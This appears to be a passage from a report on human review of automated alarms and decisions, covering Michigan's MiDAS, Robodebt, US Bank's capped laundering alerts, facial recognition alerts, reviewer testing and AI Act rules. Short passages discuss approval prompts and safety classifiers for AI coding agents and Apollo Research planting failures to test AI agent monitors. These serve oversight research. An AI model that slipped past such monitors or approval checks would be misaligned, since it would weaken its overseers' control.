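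| Fraud findings | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer only, first batch | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer only, final total | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some staff involvement, first batch | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Referred to an investigator, final total | 22,589 | 44% |

If the final total includes the whole first batch of computer-only cases, the agency reversed about 74 percent of the remaining ones. The first batch's 93 percent reversal rate was therefore unusually high, and 85 percent is the better estimate for findings made without staff. Counting findings made with and without staff, the agency reversed about 44,000 of 62,784, or 70 percent.

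### Did Michigan's staff halve the errors?

In the table, 85 percent of the findings MiDAS made by itself were wrong, compared with 44 percent when an investigator was involved. The difference may not be due to the investigators, because nobody assigned the cases to the two groups at random. The agency did not explain in its announcements how MiDAS chose which cases to pass to an investigator. If the investigators received the cases with the strongest evidence of fraud, their findings would have held up better even if they had approved everything. If they received the confusing cases instead, they helped more than the table suggests.

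The table also omits cases that an investigator examined and dropped, which would show a reviewer at work, because the review covered only people who had received a fraud penalty. The 44 percent is the share of confirmed findings that were wrong, and doesn't directly measure how often investigators dropped cases.

The formula for two checks in a row shows that investigators could have cancelled most of the false findings or none of them. If the cases sent to investigators were just like the others, 15 percent were real fraud. For 56 percent of the confirmed findings to be real, investigators who confirmed 95 percent of the real frauds would then have had to cancel about 87 percent of the false ones. But if 56 percent of the cases were already real fraud when they arrived, investigators who cancelled nothing would have produced the same result.

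A reversal also doesn't always mean that the original finding was false. In May 2017, the agency gave its reasons for the reversals in the staff group. In 72 percent of them, someone had averaged wages over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Employers often didn't, so the agency probably reversed some correct findings of fraud. The agency said that in most of the reversals across both groups, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat.

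Other differences make the comparison less reliable. The agency left out the 4,955 cases that had gone through appeals, and it rechecked the first computer-only cases a year earlier than the staff cases. It also changed the groups, from about 28,000 cases with some staff involvement in May to 22,589 cases referred to an investigator in its final figures.

Even without a comparison group, the staff cases show that human involvement left many errors in place. More than four in ten of these Michigan findings were later reversed. Most of the reversals came from the use of averaged wages. Other reasons accounted for only about 1,900 reversals, or 13 percent of the staff cases reviewed by May. An investigator who relied on the same averaged wages as the software would be misled in the same way, because the wrong findings would look valid in the file. Calling the employer would have helped with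 these cases far more than reviewing the file again.

The consequences lasted for years. The Associated Press (2017) reported that Michigan had dropped criminal charges against 186 people. The state refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 residents, according to *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (State of Michigan, 2019). Undark reports that more than a thousand people had filed for bankruptcy. According to Carr, a court approved a further $20 million in January 2024 for about 3,000 of those affected.

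### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services had for years compared what welfare recipients said they earned with what their employers told the tax office. Each year, staff reviewed about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. The department could demand money back only after these checks.

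The scheme later known as Robodebt replaced most of this. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, later investigated it. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces the overview of the commission's report. The government planned to start with 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, which would have taken staff 43 years at the old rate of 20,000 files a year. It expected the package of measures that included the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The commission found that the predicted savings depended on reducing human involvement, and preferably removing it.

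Under the new system, recipients received a letter asking them to go online and explain the discrepancy. If they didn't reply, or didn't give details that the system accepted, it spread their earnings evenly over the period the employer had reported, which was often the whole financial year. For example, someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose their job and claim benefits. The system would spread those earnings over 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each, so the person would appear to have had an income while unemployed and to owe the benefits back. Australian law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might conflict with it.

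The department had good reason to expect that many people wouldn't reply. In 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people contacted it. Some letters went to old addresses. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters to make people use the website. After the full launch in September 2016, it sent about 20,000 notices a week, as many as its officers had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017, it had based debts on averaged earnings for 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had been through the online system.

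AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating these debts or notifying people of them. Review was also removed as the quality of the cases fell. Officers had been seeing the most suspicious discrepancies, which the commission thought had probably already yielded most of the money owed. The remaining cases were likely to include more innocent people, so they needed more checking for each real overpayment.

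Keeping a person in the process wouldn't have been enough to prevent unfair debts. In 2015, the department ran a manual version in which staff handled the cases, but if a recipient didn't respond, they still relied on the employer's figures to raise a debt. Those staff could have followed their rules correctly and still processed thousands of unfair debts. The earlier compliance officers protected recipients better because they obtained pay records that the computer did not have.

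According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*, 526,000 people received debt notices. The government kept the scheme going until November 2019, when it stopped raising debts solely from averaged income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) records that the government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero all debts that relied on averaging. In its recommendations on automation, the Commission asked for a clear way for people to challenge automated decisions, publication of the rules behind them and possibly a body to audit them, but not for a person to check every decision before it took effect.

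### Alerts that went around the reviewer

New Orleans required human review of facial recognition results, but its police received alerts through another channel. In 2022, the city relaxed its ban on the technology, which compares faces on camera with photographs of wanted people. Police could use it to investigate violent crimes, provided a human operator checked the result before anyone acted on it, according to The Register's *Show us your face* (2025).

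From early 2023, however, officers were also getting alerts from Project NOLA, a private nonprofit with more than 200 facial recognition cameras in the city. Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial* (2025), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that Project NOLA entered the details of wanted people from police press releases and social media posts. When a camera found a possible match, an app immediately sent an alert to officers' phones. Project NOLA had no formal contract with the city, and individual officers downloaded the app and signed up for the alerts themselves.

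This did not require a manager to dismiss a reviewer. An officer in the street could still compare the person with the photograph, but the same officer would also carry out the response, perhaps within seconds. The comparison is also difficult, as the experiment with passport officers showed.

Police chief Anne Kirkpatrick ordered the automatic alerts turned off on April 8, 2025, until she was sure they complied with the law, according to Reason. The Louisiana State Police and federal agencies continued to receive them. On May 16, ten inmates escaped from the city's jail. Project NOLA said its cameras found two of them less than ten minutes after it received their details, which led to one arrest. Kirkpatrick called such technology critical and said she wanted the city to run its own live system.

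The arrest shows how useful an immediate alert can be, but without a count of the false matches, nobody can say how much harm the lack of a human check caused. Kirkpatrick told the Post that her department was examining how many officers had used the alerts and what arrests had followed. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) reports that by July 2025 the City Council was considering an ordinance that would authorise continued use of Project NOLA's live system.

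### How US Bank fitted its alerts to its staff

An organisation can also keep its reviewers but send them fewer alerts. US Bank, then the fifth largest bank in the United States, did this for years with alerts about money laundering. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, and most use software to find them. In 2018, the bank's parent company agreed to pay $528 million to settle criminal charges over this and other failures. The *Statement of Facts* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, quotes the bank's own memos, and the parent company accepted its account as accurate.

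US Bank's monitoring software gave each transaction a monthly score for how unusual it was. Banks normally choose a score that represents a certain level of risk and investigate everything at or above it. On the vendor's advice, US Bank instead set the software to produce a fixed number of alerts, which was 1,500 a month in 2004 and 500 by 2009, although the bank had grown. With a fixed number, the score needed to trigger an alert rises whenever suspicious activity increases, so reviewers would still see 500 alerts a month if twice as many customers laundered money.

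A second set of tools searched for particular warning signs, and the bank capped the alerts from the six searches that usually produced the most. It used what it called "triage" for some alerts about wire transfers. One report in June 2013 listed more than 57,000 customers, possibly with duplicates, and investigators looked at fewer than 100 of them.

The reason was staffing. The bank had over $340 billion in assets, but for much of the period it had only 25 to 30 investigators, and in 2012 it had 32. As early as 2005, the bank described the limits in its documents as "increasingly based on staffing levels". In 2009, the officer in charge of the programme warned that his staff was "stretched dangerously thin" and asked for a meeting about hiring. He got no answer and wrote again the following April. Several months later, the bank hired two more people.

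The bank knew from its own tests that it was discarding useful alerts. Each month, investigators took a few items from just below the cut-off and checked them as if they were alerts. By October 2009, they had examined 47 such items and filed reports on 17. That is 36 percent, although the memo recording the result gives 26. In the year to November 2011, the average share that deserved a report was between 30 and 80 percent for each of the four searches the bank tested. These rates were far higher than for the gun alerts discussed earlier, fewer than 1 percent of which might be real. Staff on the committee that set the limits wanted to investigate more of the items below the cut-off, but the bank did not provide the people to do it.

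The bank stopped the tests in about April 2012. The reason recorded in the official minutes was that most of the customers concerned would eventually cross the threshold anyway. The employee who came up with this explanation admitted that it rested on a small sample, in which fewer than half had done so. The actual main reason was that the tests kept finding suspicious activity that the bank lacked the resources to handle. The employee who wrote the minutes left this out partly because he knew the regulator would object.

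A new officer who arrived in July 2012 ordered an end to the bank's fixed number of monthly alerts, which had been based on staffing. Staff replaced it with a score threshold chosen to give roughly the same number, so investigators continued to see about as many alerts as before, between 380 and 610 a month. The caps on the searches lasted until 2014.

After the investigation began, the bank checked what it had missed in just the six months before it changed its practices. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, this analysis generated another 24,179 alerts and led to 2,121 reports. That is about one report for every 11 alerts, a lower share than in the tests, presumably because the tests had looked only just below the cut-off. Split among 32 investigators, the extra alerts would have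 come to about 29 a week each, which suggests that the bank needed many more investigators and that having the existing ones work faster would not have been enough.

The investigators may have judged every alert they received carefully. Measuring only their accuracy would have revealed no problem, because the bank had shifted the errors to the machine, which failed to flag cases for them to review.

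### Approval prompts in coding tools

AI coding agents, which write code and run commands on a user's computer, have usually asked the user to approve commands before running them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of the prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work in a practice environment and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6 percent of these commands, and those who had already seen 50 or more prompts stopped only about 5 percent, while an automated classifier stopped 89 percent. In August 2026, the company made the classifier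 the default on most individual and team plans, but manual approval returns if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic published these figures to justify the change to its own product, and testers may take less care with a practice project than users do with their own work. The 97 percent approval rate is also weak evidence of inattention by itself, because most commands are safe. Still, the reported decline over a session fits the research on alarm fatigue, and the company still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

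### Organisations that added review

ShotSpotter increased human review over time. The company installed its first microphones in Redwood City, California, in 1996, and for years left emergency dispatchers and the police to judge each possible gunshot. It added its own reviewers in 2011, according to the Associated Press. In 2013, a company employee testified that the system sometimes gave false positives because "it doesn't have an ear to listen".

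ShotSpotter moved the first check from its customers to itself. That made the product easier to sell, since police departments no longer had to sort the raw alerts. The company has since promoted its human reviewers as an advantage. When the Associated Press reported on how they work, a vice-president answered that reviewing millions of incidents had proved that people add "value, accuracy and consistency". Outsiders can't check that claim, but the company's promotion of its reviewers shows that a company can have a commercial reason to pay for review.

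Michigan restored staff decisions after removing them. Since August 2015, trained staff have investigated and decided every fraud case, contacting the claimant or the employer if they need more information, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's statement to Michigan Public. Contacting them matters most, because it gives the reviewer evidence that the computer lacks. A settlement in early 2017 bound the agency to the return to staff decisions, as it announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The agency later also created a separate investigations division. It has not published a reversal rate for the new decisions to compare with the old rates of 85 and 44 percent.

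The police who had to respond to burglar alarms were the ones who demanded human review. Most of the burglar alarms they attend are false, often because an owner or employee has set them off by accident. Some American police departments therefore adopted a policy called verified response, under which they send officers only after someone has confirmed signs of a break-in, either on the spot or by camera. Salt Lake City introduced such a rule in 2000. Alarms that a person sets off deliberately, such as a panic button in a shop, are usually exempt.

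Before verified response, alarm companies and property owners could pass every alert to the police at little cost to themselves, and the police paid for the wasted visits. Under verified response, the owner or the alarm company has to pay for a guard or a camera operator to check alerts. Police are in a strong position to insist on this because they control the response. Students at a school and people who receive benefits have no comparable way to refuse unchecked alerts. One drawback of the policy is that a real burglar gains whatever time the guard takes to arrive.

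### Dropping the alarm

An organisation that can't keep up with reviewing its false alarms may decide to stop using the alarm system. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tested Wi-AI, a system that looks for hidden weapons by detecting how bodies and objects disturb Wi-Fi signals. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reported in November that the school had switched it off because it kept mistaking binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons. The school kept its older walk-through detectors and will get a refund for Wi-AI.

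The school had hoped for 95 percent accuracy, and the superintendent said the system came nowhere near it. Even at that target, if the system wrongly flagged 5 percent of students, a school of 1,500 would have 75 false alarms every morning. Wi-AI has no camera, so a remote reviewer would have no picture to check, and someone would have to find each flagged student and look in the bag.

CurvePoint, which makes Wi-AI, says that Hempfield was a test site and that the company isn't currently supporting working installations anywhere. Schools ought to test such systems and reject those that fail, so the Hempfield case is better evidence of a sensible trial than of a school giving up on an established alarm. The superintendent said he was open to testing the technology again.

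### Plans to automate review

ShotSpotter's owner, SoundThinking, now has financial reasons to look for savings. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a report to investors for the quarter that ended in June, shows that revenue for the first half of the year fell to $48.1 million, from $54.2 million a year earlier. Over the same period, the company's loss grew from $4.6 million to $11.8 million, and the direct cost of providing its services rose slightly, from $23.8 million to $24.7 million.

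SoundThinking is cutting its workforce and other costs to save an expected $4 million a year, according to Quartr's *SoundThinking (SSTI) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). A machine-written summary of an earlier investor call, published by MarketBeat (2026), mentions investment in "agentic automation" and a board review of efficiency. It is unclear from these summaries whether any of the savings will come from the people who listen for gunshots, and the automation could just as well be software for sales, accounts or police paperwork. The summaries are evidence of pressure on the company, but not of a plan to remove the reviewers.

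SoundThinking also has reasons to keep its human reviewers. Courts have heard evidence about their judgement, and the company has spent years telling customers that people improve its results. Removing the reviewers would be easier to explain if the company first published a test in which the software did as well without them.

### How common is removal?

These cases establish that removal and thinning happen, but they cannot show how often. They became public in ways that favour some outcomes over others:

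| Case | What happened to review | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Removed, then restored | Lawsuits and pressure from a congressman |
| Robodebt | Mostly removed | Complaints, press reports and a Royal Commission |
| New Orleans | Bypassed | A newspaper investigation |
| US Bank | Thinned | A criminal investigation with access to internal memos |
| ShotSpotter | Added by the vendor | Court testimony and the company's own statements |
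| Hempfield | Alarm dropped after a trial | A superintendent's television interview |

The known cases of removing human review are likely to be worse than average, because removals that work well usually leave no public trace. Suppose a bank stops having staff check suspicious card payments and instead texts customers to confirm each one. If this catches as much fraud and annoys fewer people, no journalist will investigate it, whereas a removal that harms thousands of people ends in court. It would therefore be wrong to infer from Michigan and Robodebt that removing review usually ends in disaster.

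Thinning is probably more common than the single case here suggests, because it is easy to hide. US Bank's staff concealed the caps from a regulator that was already examining its programme, and a school district or hospital that gives its reviewers less time for each alert has no bank examiner to conceal it from. In 2013, two of US Bank's new compliance officers drafted a presentation for its chief executive that described how the regulator had acted against other banks over similar problems. This suggests that the practice was wider, but doesn't show how wide.

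The coding tool is the only case with a measured rate of removal, because its developer can count how often users switch the prompts off. But those users decide for themselves and can do it for free by changing one setting. An organisation has to change contracts and jobs to remove its reviewers, so the coding tool's rate can't be used to estimate how often organisations do this.

A fair estimate would start with a list of alarm systems drawn up before anyone knew what became of them, such as every school district that bought gun detection in 2023. Each year, researchers could ask each one who reviews the alerts, how many those people see, how long they spend on each and what share they cancel. The last two answers would help identify review that exists in name only. If a district's staff cancelled 95 percent of alerts in the first year and 10 percent in the third, either the detector had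 become much better or the reviewers had stopped looking. Researchers could find out which by giving the reviewers test alerts with known answers.

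## What keeps human review working and in place?

Nominal review is a review stage that still exists on paper but no longer changes outcomes. An organisation can employ reviewers and advertise "human verification" while they confirm whatever the machine flags. This may be detectable from the organisation's own logs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends comparing how often reviewers overrule a machine with the machine's measured error rate. Suppose one alert in ten is false. A reviewer who catches 95 percent of false alarms has less than a 1 percent chance of confirming 50 alerts in a row, so a log showing such a run is strong evidence that nobody is checking.

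A normal cancellation rate is weak evidence of good review, because a reviewer who cancels alerts at random can have one too. To find out which reviewers cancel the right alerts, someone has to test them on alerts whose correct answers are already known.

### Planting test cases

Airports have the most experience with testing reviewers by planting threats. Their X-ray machines run software called threat image projection, which inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The officer at the screen must respond as if the threat were real, and the system records whether they found it. Planted threats make targets less rare, which should weaken the rare-target effect. They also give officers regular feedback, which real threats almost never do.

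Many countries require threat image projection software, which inserts fake threats into X-ray images of baggage, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At many European airports, officers who find too few of these planted threats must take extra training and pass a test before they return to screening. At the airport the researchers studied, officers found 88 percent of planted threats on average.

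That figure may overstate the officers' skill, because some planted threats look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to rate the realism of 600 of the images. After adjusting for how the images were chosen, they found that 34 percent showed an object in an impossible position or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 percent of images of loose items in a tray but only 8 percent of images of bags. An officer who learns to spot the unrealistic images will score well without getting better at finding real guns. The researchers conclude that the system still serves its purpose because two-thirds of the images looked realistic, but they did not test whether officers who see planted threats catch more real ones.

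A gun-detection company could plant clips in the same way, using actors and replica weapons in front of its customers' cameras. The clips would need to show both guns and harmless objects, because a reviewer who cancels every alert would get all the false alarms right. The invented school district would have to add about 100 planted guns to its 1,009 monthly alerts for a tenth of the alerts to show a gun. Reviewing them at $5 each would cost about $500 a month, plus the work of filming them.

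Planting test clips also risks a false report to 911, where confirmed gun alerts are sent. The system would have to intercept every confirmed test before it got there. Airports mostly avoid this risk because an officer who reports a planted threat sets off a bag search at worst. Reviewers might also mistake a strange but real clip for a test, so they should have to treat every clip as real until the system identifies it as a test.

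*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) notes that some medical laboratories must test samples whose known results are withheld from them, alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions. The paper recommends that AI companies measure their human reviewers in the same way. Apollo Research, a firm that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, has planted failures in records of AI agents' work to see how many the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI miss. Nobody has published a comparable test of the people who handle what those monitors flag.

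### How many test cases are enough?

Suppose a manager wants to know whether a reviewer still rejects 95 percent of false alarms or has slipped to 80 percent. The manager plants some false alarms and passes anyone who cancels at least 90 percent of them. Luck will sometimes fail the good reviewer or pass the poor one:

| Planted false alarms | Must cancel at least | Chance that a 95% reviewer fails | Chance that an 80% reviewer passes |
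|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9% | 38% |
| 20 | 18 | 8% | 21% |
| 50 | 45 | 4% | 5% |
| 100 | 90 | 1% | 1% |

Ten tests are nearly useless for catching the poor reviewer. Fifty is the smallest number that keeps both chances below 5 percent. Fifty tests would add only 5 percent to the invented district's work in one month, or about $250.

Detecting smaller differences takes much larger tests. A reviewer who confirms 95 percent of real guns misses five times as many as one who confirms 99 percent, but telling them apart with the same confidence takes about 180 planted guns. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 flawed and 100 sound cases would reveal a large shortfall in skill in one of their simulated organisations. The same test would be too small to detect the skill lost in a single period, so a manager who waits for a clear result may be late to notice a slow decline.

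Testing reviewers is also hardest where there are few alerts. If better software raises only ten alerts a month, planting 50 false alarms adds as many alerts as five months of real work. A vendor whose reviewers serve hundreds of schools can test each reviewer far more easily than a single district can.

The choice of cases matters as much as their number. If a tenth of the planted false alarms are look-alikes, a set of 50 contains five, which is too few to show how the reviewer handles them. Past mistakes, such as the clips of the clarinet in Florida and the bag of crisps in Maryland, would make good test cases.

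### Judging before seeing the machine's verdict

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. The organisation can then track how often the two disagree. The record also shows what the reviewer would have decided alone, which helps measure how far the reviewer and the machine tend to fail on the same cases.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs of this kind in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an online experiment in which 199 people made decisions about food with advice from a simulated AI. People followed wrong advice less often when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when they were simply shown the advice with an explanation. Such designs seem to work better than telling people to check the machine, which had no measurable effect in Skitka's flight experiment.

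The participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, which is a reason to expect an organisation to drop those designs. Human review also takes time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which experts oversaw an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by grading every test themselves and comparing their results with the AI's, which undermined the savings from the AI and made the work unpleasant.

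The method adds little work for a gun-detection reviewer, since looking at the clip is most of the job anyway. It would add much more for a bank analyst with a long file, so the bank might use it only for a random sample of cases.

### Limits on workload and shifts

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* sets a simple condition for workload, that the time available for a decision must exceed the time a competent reviewer needs. Averages can hide a failure to meet it. Suppose each review takes 30 seconds and alerts arrive at random. Standard queueing formulas then give the average time an alert waits before anyone opens it:

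| Alerts an hour | Share of the reviewer's time spent reviewing | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 15 seconds |
| 96 | 80% | 1 minute |
| 114 | 95% | 4 minutes 45 seconds |

When reviewers are idle for half the hour, nearly doubling their work makes the average wait 19 times as long, unless they hurry. Their spare time is therefore part of what the organisation is paying for, although a manager who sees them idle may think the centre has too many reviewers.

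Any cap on workload needs a rule for the alerts above it. US Bank limited the alerts that reached its investigators and never looked at most of the rest. It is better to send the overflow to other reviewers, which costs money, or to decide openly which alerts will get a response without review. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, argues that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on appointing competent people.

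The evidence for limiting shifts is weaker. The students in the two-hour radar experiment and Anthropic's testers both did worse over time, but neither result shows how long a gun-detection reviewer can work well. An organisation that plants test cases could find out by comparing reviewers' scores early and late in a shift.

A ten-minute break every hour raises the number of people needed to cover one screen around the clock from 4.2 to about five. At the $30,000 wage used earlier, the extra staffing costs roughly $25,000 a year. Vendors can absorb that more easily than schools because a colleague at the vendor can take over the screen.

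### Outside evidence and cancellations that arrive

A phone call to the school can catch look-alikes that a second viewer of the same clip would miss, but it takes time, so it makes sense to require more evidence for more drastic responses. A school could ask an officer already in the building to check while someone phones the office, and require confirmation from a second source only before it sends armed police or locks every classroom. If a shooting is clearly under way, nobody should wait for a call.

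A cancellation also has to reach everyone who received the alert, which effectively did not happen at Kenwood High School. The simplest remedy is to send unreviewed alerts only to reviewers. If others need early notice, the cancellation should replace the alert on their screens instead of arriving as a separate message they may overlook. In the earlier example with a dozen extra recipients, a display that made them ten times less likely to act on a cancelled alert would cut needless police visits from about 11 a month to about one.

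Both remedies take few resources, though with the first, a principal would learn of a real gun a minute or two later. Districts could check the whole chain by planting a test alert, cancelling it and asking each recipient a few minutes later what they believe is happening.

### Practice floors

A practice floor is a minimum amount of recent work that a person must do to remain qualified. Gan and Gan describe the American rules for licensed nuclear reactor operators, who must do the job for at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter, about 11 percent of full-time hours. Operators who fall short must work 40 hours under supervision before they resume. All operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator if necessary.

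To fly a type of aircraft, an airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in it in the previous 90 days. There is some evidence that recent practice matters. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly chosen airline pilots, in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience did. Pilots who had flown more recently may also differ in other ways, so the study doesn't prove that practice improved their performance.

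A minimum standard can fail to preserve the skill it is meant to protect. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was not in a good position to tell how often pilots did this. Maintaining skill is also a concern in airport security. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* reports that international rules require recurrent training because officers need it to keep their detection rates high.

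A full-time gun-detection reviewer easily gets enough practice at cancelling alerts. School staff who see a few alerts a month, and dispatchers who almost never see a false one, are the most likely to need a required minimum. Hours on duty would be a poor measure of their practice. Gan and Gan suggest copying the structure of the reactor rules, which combine a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular tests and a supervised return for anyone who falls short. However, they suggest basing the minimum on the share of errors that the organisation needs people to detect.

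### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on "providers", who make AI systems, and "deployers", who use them. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page explains that these people must be able to monitor, interpret and override the system, and be aware that they may rely on it too much. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

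Neither article sets a minimum rejection rate. Gan and Gan add that the Act doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work. Regulators therefore have to decide what counts as effective oversight. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) compares two ways of doing this. One is a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has heard about over-reliance and has a stop button. The other is an experiment in which researchers record whether overseers watching the system for a set time notice and correct its errors.

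A checklist is cheaper than an experiment, but an organisation could meet every item on it while its reviewers confirm every alarm. The students in Skitka's study knew that the automated aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions. An experiment would reveal this kind of over-reliance, though regulators would have to specify realistic test cases and pay for enough of them.

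The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera). No one may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks matter because a second person who sees the first one's answer may simply agree. But two people comparing the same blurred photographs can still make the same mistake. A recital in the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says the two may come from the same organisation and may include the person operating the system.

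*Article 14* also makes a large exception to the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate. Police and border officers are among the people most likely to detain someone because of a false match, so the exception could remove the second check where an error does the most harm. The argument for the exception is that a wanted person may leave before a second officer has looked at the photographs.

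These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, moved the start date for high-risk systems in areas such as law enforcement, education and biometrics from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, which could include some hospital monitors, the duties start on August 2, 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that technical standards were late and some countries had not yet set up their regulators. The new dates are fixed, so a further delay in the standards would not postpone them.

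Systems already on the market before those dates come under the Act only if their makers significantly change the design afterwards. A separate rule covers systems intended for public authorities. Some alarm systems could run for years without meeting Article 14, and others may never fall under it; the Act's entry on credit scoring, for instance, excludes AI that detects financial fraud. The Omnibus also softened a wider duty to teach staff about AI. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that organisations must support such learning but need not guarantee any particular level of it, while the specific training duty in Article 26 remains.

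### A court ruling that rewards looking

The American court decision in *United States v. Wilson* (2021) gave online platforms a reason, largely unrelated to accuracy, to keep human reviewers. The case began when Google's software flagged four images attached to a man's email because they matched pictures that Google employees had previously identified as child sexual abuse. The software compares hashes, short codes computed from each file, so it recognises copies of known images. Google reported the files without any employee opening them, and a police officer then opened them without a warrant.

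American police normally need a warrant for a search, but they may repeat a private company's search without one as long as they don't go further. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, ruled that the officer had gone further, because no Google employee had looked at those files. It overturned the conviction.

If an employee views a file before the platform reports it, an officer can look at the same file without waiting for a warrant. If nobody views it, police in those states may need a warrant first, and an officer who opens the file without one could lose the evidence. The platform doesn't bear that loss, but it has a reason to make its reports useful. Two other federal appeals courts had previously allowed police to open files that software had matched and no employee had viewed, so the pressure on platforms to have employees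 view files varies across the country.

This review would be hard to justify by the cost formula used earlier, since a match with a known image is rarely wrong. The ruling adds a benefit that does not shrink as the machine improves. But a reviewer only has to open the file to secure that benefit, even if they judge it carelessly. The review also burdens employees, who have to look at images of abuse. Congress could not easily turn the incentive into a duty. If the government ordered platforms to search users' files, courts might treat the companies as agents of the state, and their searches would then need warrants too.

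### American rules on weapon alerts

Several American states have written human review into plans for gun detection, in language that favours companies with staffed centres. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses, publishes model bills for states to copy. Its *Use of AI Firearm Detection Software in Schools* requires the vendor to run a "constantly monitored operations center" with "highly trained analysts", whose stated task is to communicate possible threats quickly. The bill doesn't require the analysts to cancel false alarms, and it sets no figure for how many they should catch.

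A measure published by the Louisiana Legislature and a Kansas tender on the procurement site BidNet Direct use similar words, although the Kansas tender also requires analysts to assess threats. The Sentinel's *AI gun detection software coming to Kansas schools* (2025) reported that three companies were bidding for the $10 million Kansas contract.

Commercial interest may help to keep such clauses in place. Fortune (2024) reported that Missouri had passed legislation geared towards ZeroEyes, with $2.5 million in matching grants for schools. A co-founder of ZeroEyes denied paying legislators to write the company into their bills. A vendor that already employs reviewers gains from a law that requires them, because the law shuts out cheaper rivals that have no monitoring centre. It would have less reason to support a law that made it publish its reviewers' error rates.

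Other bills require the machines but leave schools to pay for the human checks. In March 2026, Georgia was close to passing a bill that would put weapon detectors in every public school. The Los Angeles Times' *Georgia could become the first state to require weapon detection* (2026) reported that a system could cost $10,000 or more and that school employees would have to staff the entrances and search bags. Even supporters of the technology acknowledged that too many false alarms can make searchers less attentive. Legislators said districts could buy detectors with existing safety grants, but a school official in Cobb County told Education Week (2026) that many districts had already committed that money to school police.

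Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 5956* (2026) would set a stricter rule on review by forbidding schools to refer a student to the police based solely on data from surveillance technology "without independent human investigation and consideration of context". The bill counts video analytics as surveillance technology, and a three-second look at the flagged clip would hardly count as an independent investigation. A separate clause allows schools to give student information to the police when serious physical harm is imminent. The bill doesn't specify how the two clauses would work together in the most important case, when software reports a gun.

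Some states are still gathering evidence. The Maryland General Assembly (2025) required the state's Center for School Safety to finish its study of weapons detection by December 2026. Minnesota legislators considered a pilot programme with a formal evaluation, according to MinneapoliMedia's *Minnesota Lawmakers Advance AI School Surveillance Pilot, Raising Safety and Privacy Debate* (2026). In New Jersey, the sponsors of bills on police AI want to learn how officers use it before choosing restrictions, according to Janoski's *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software* (2026).

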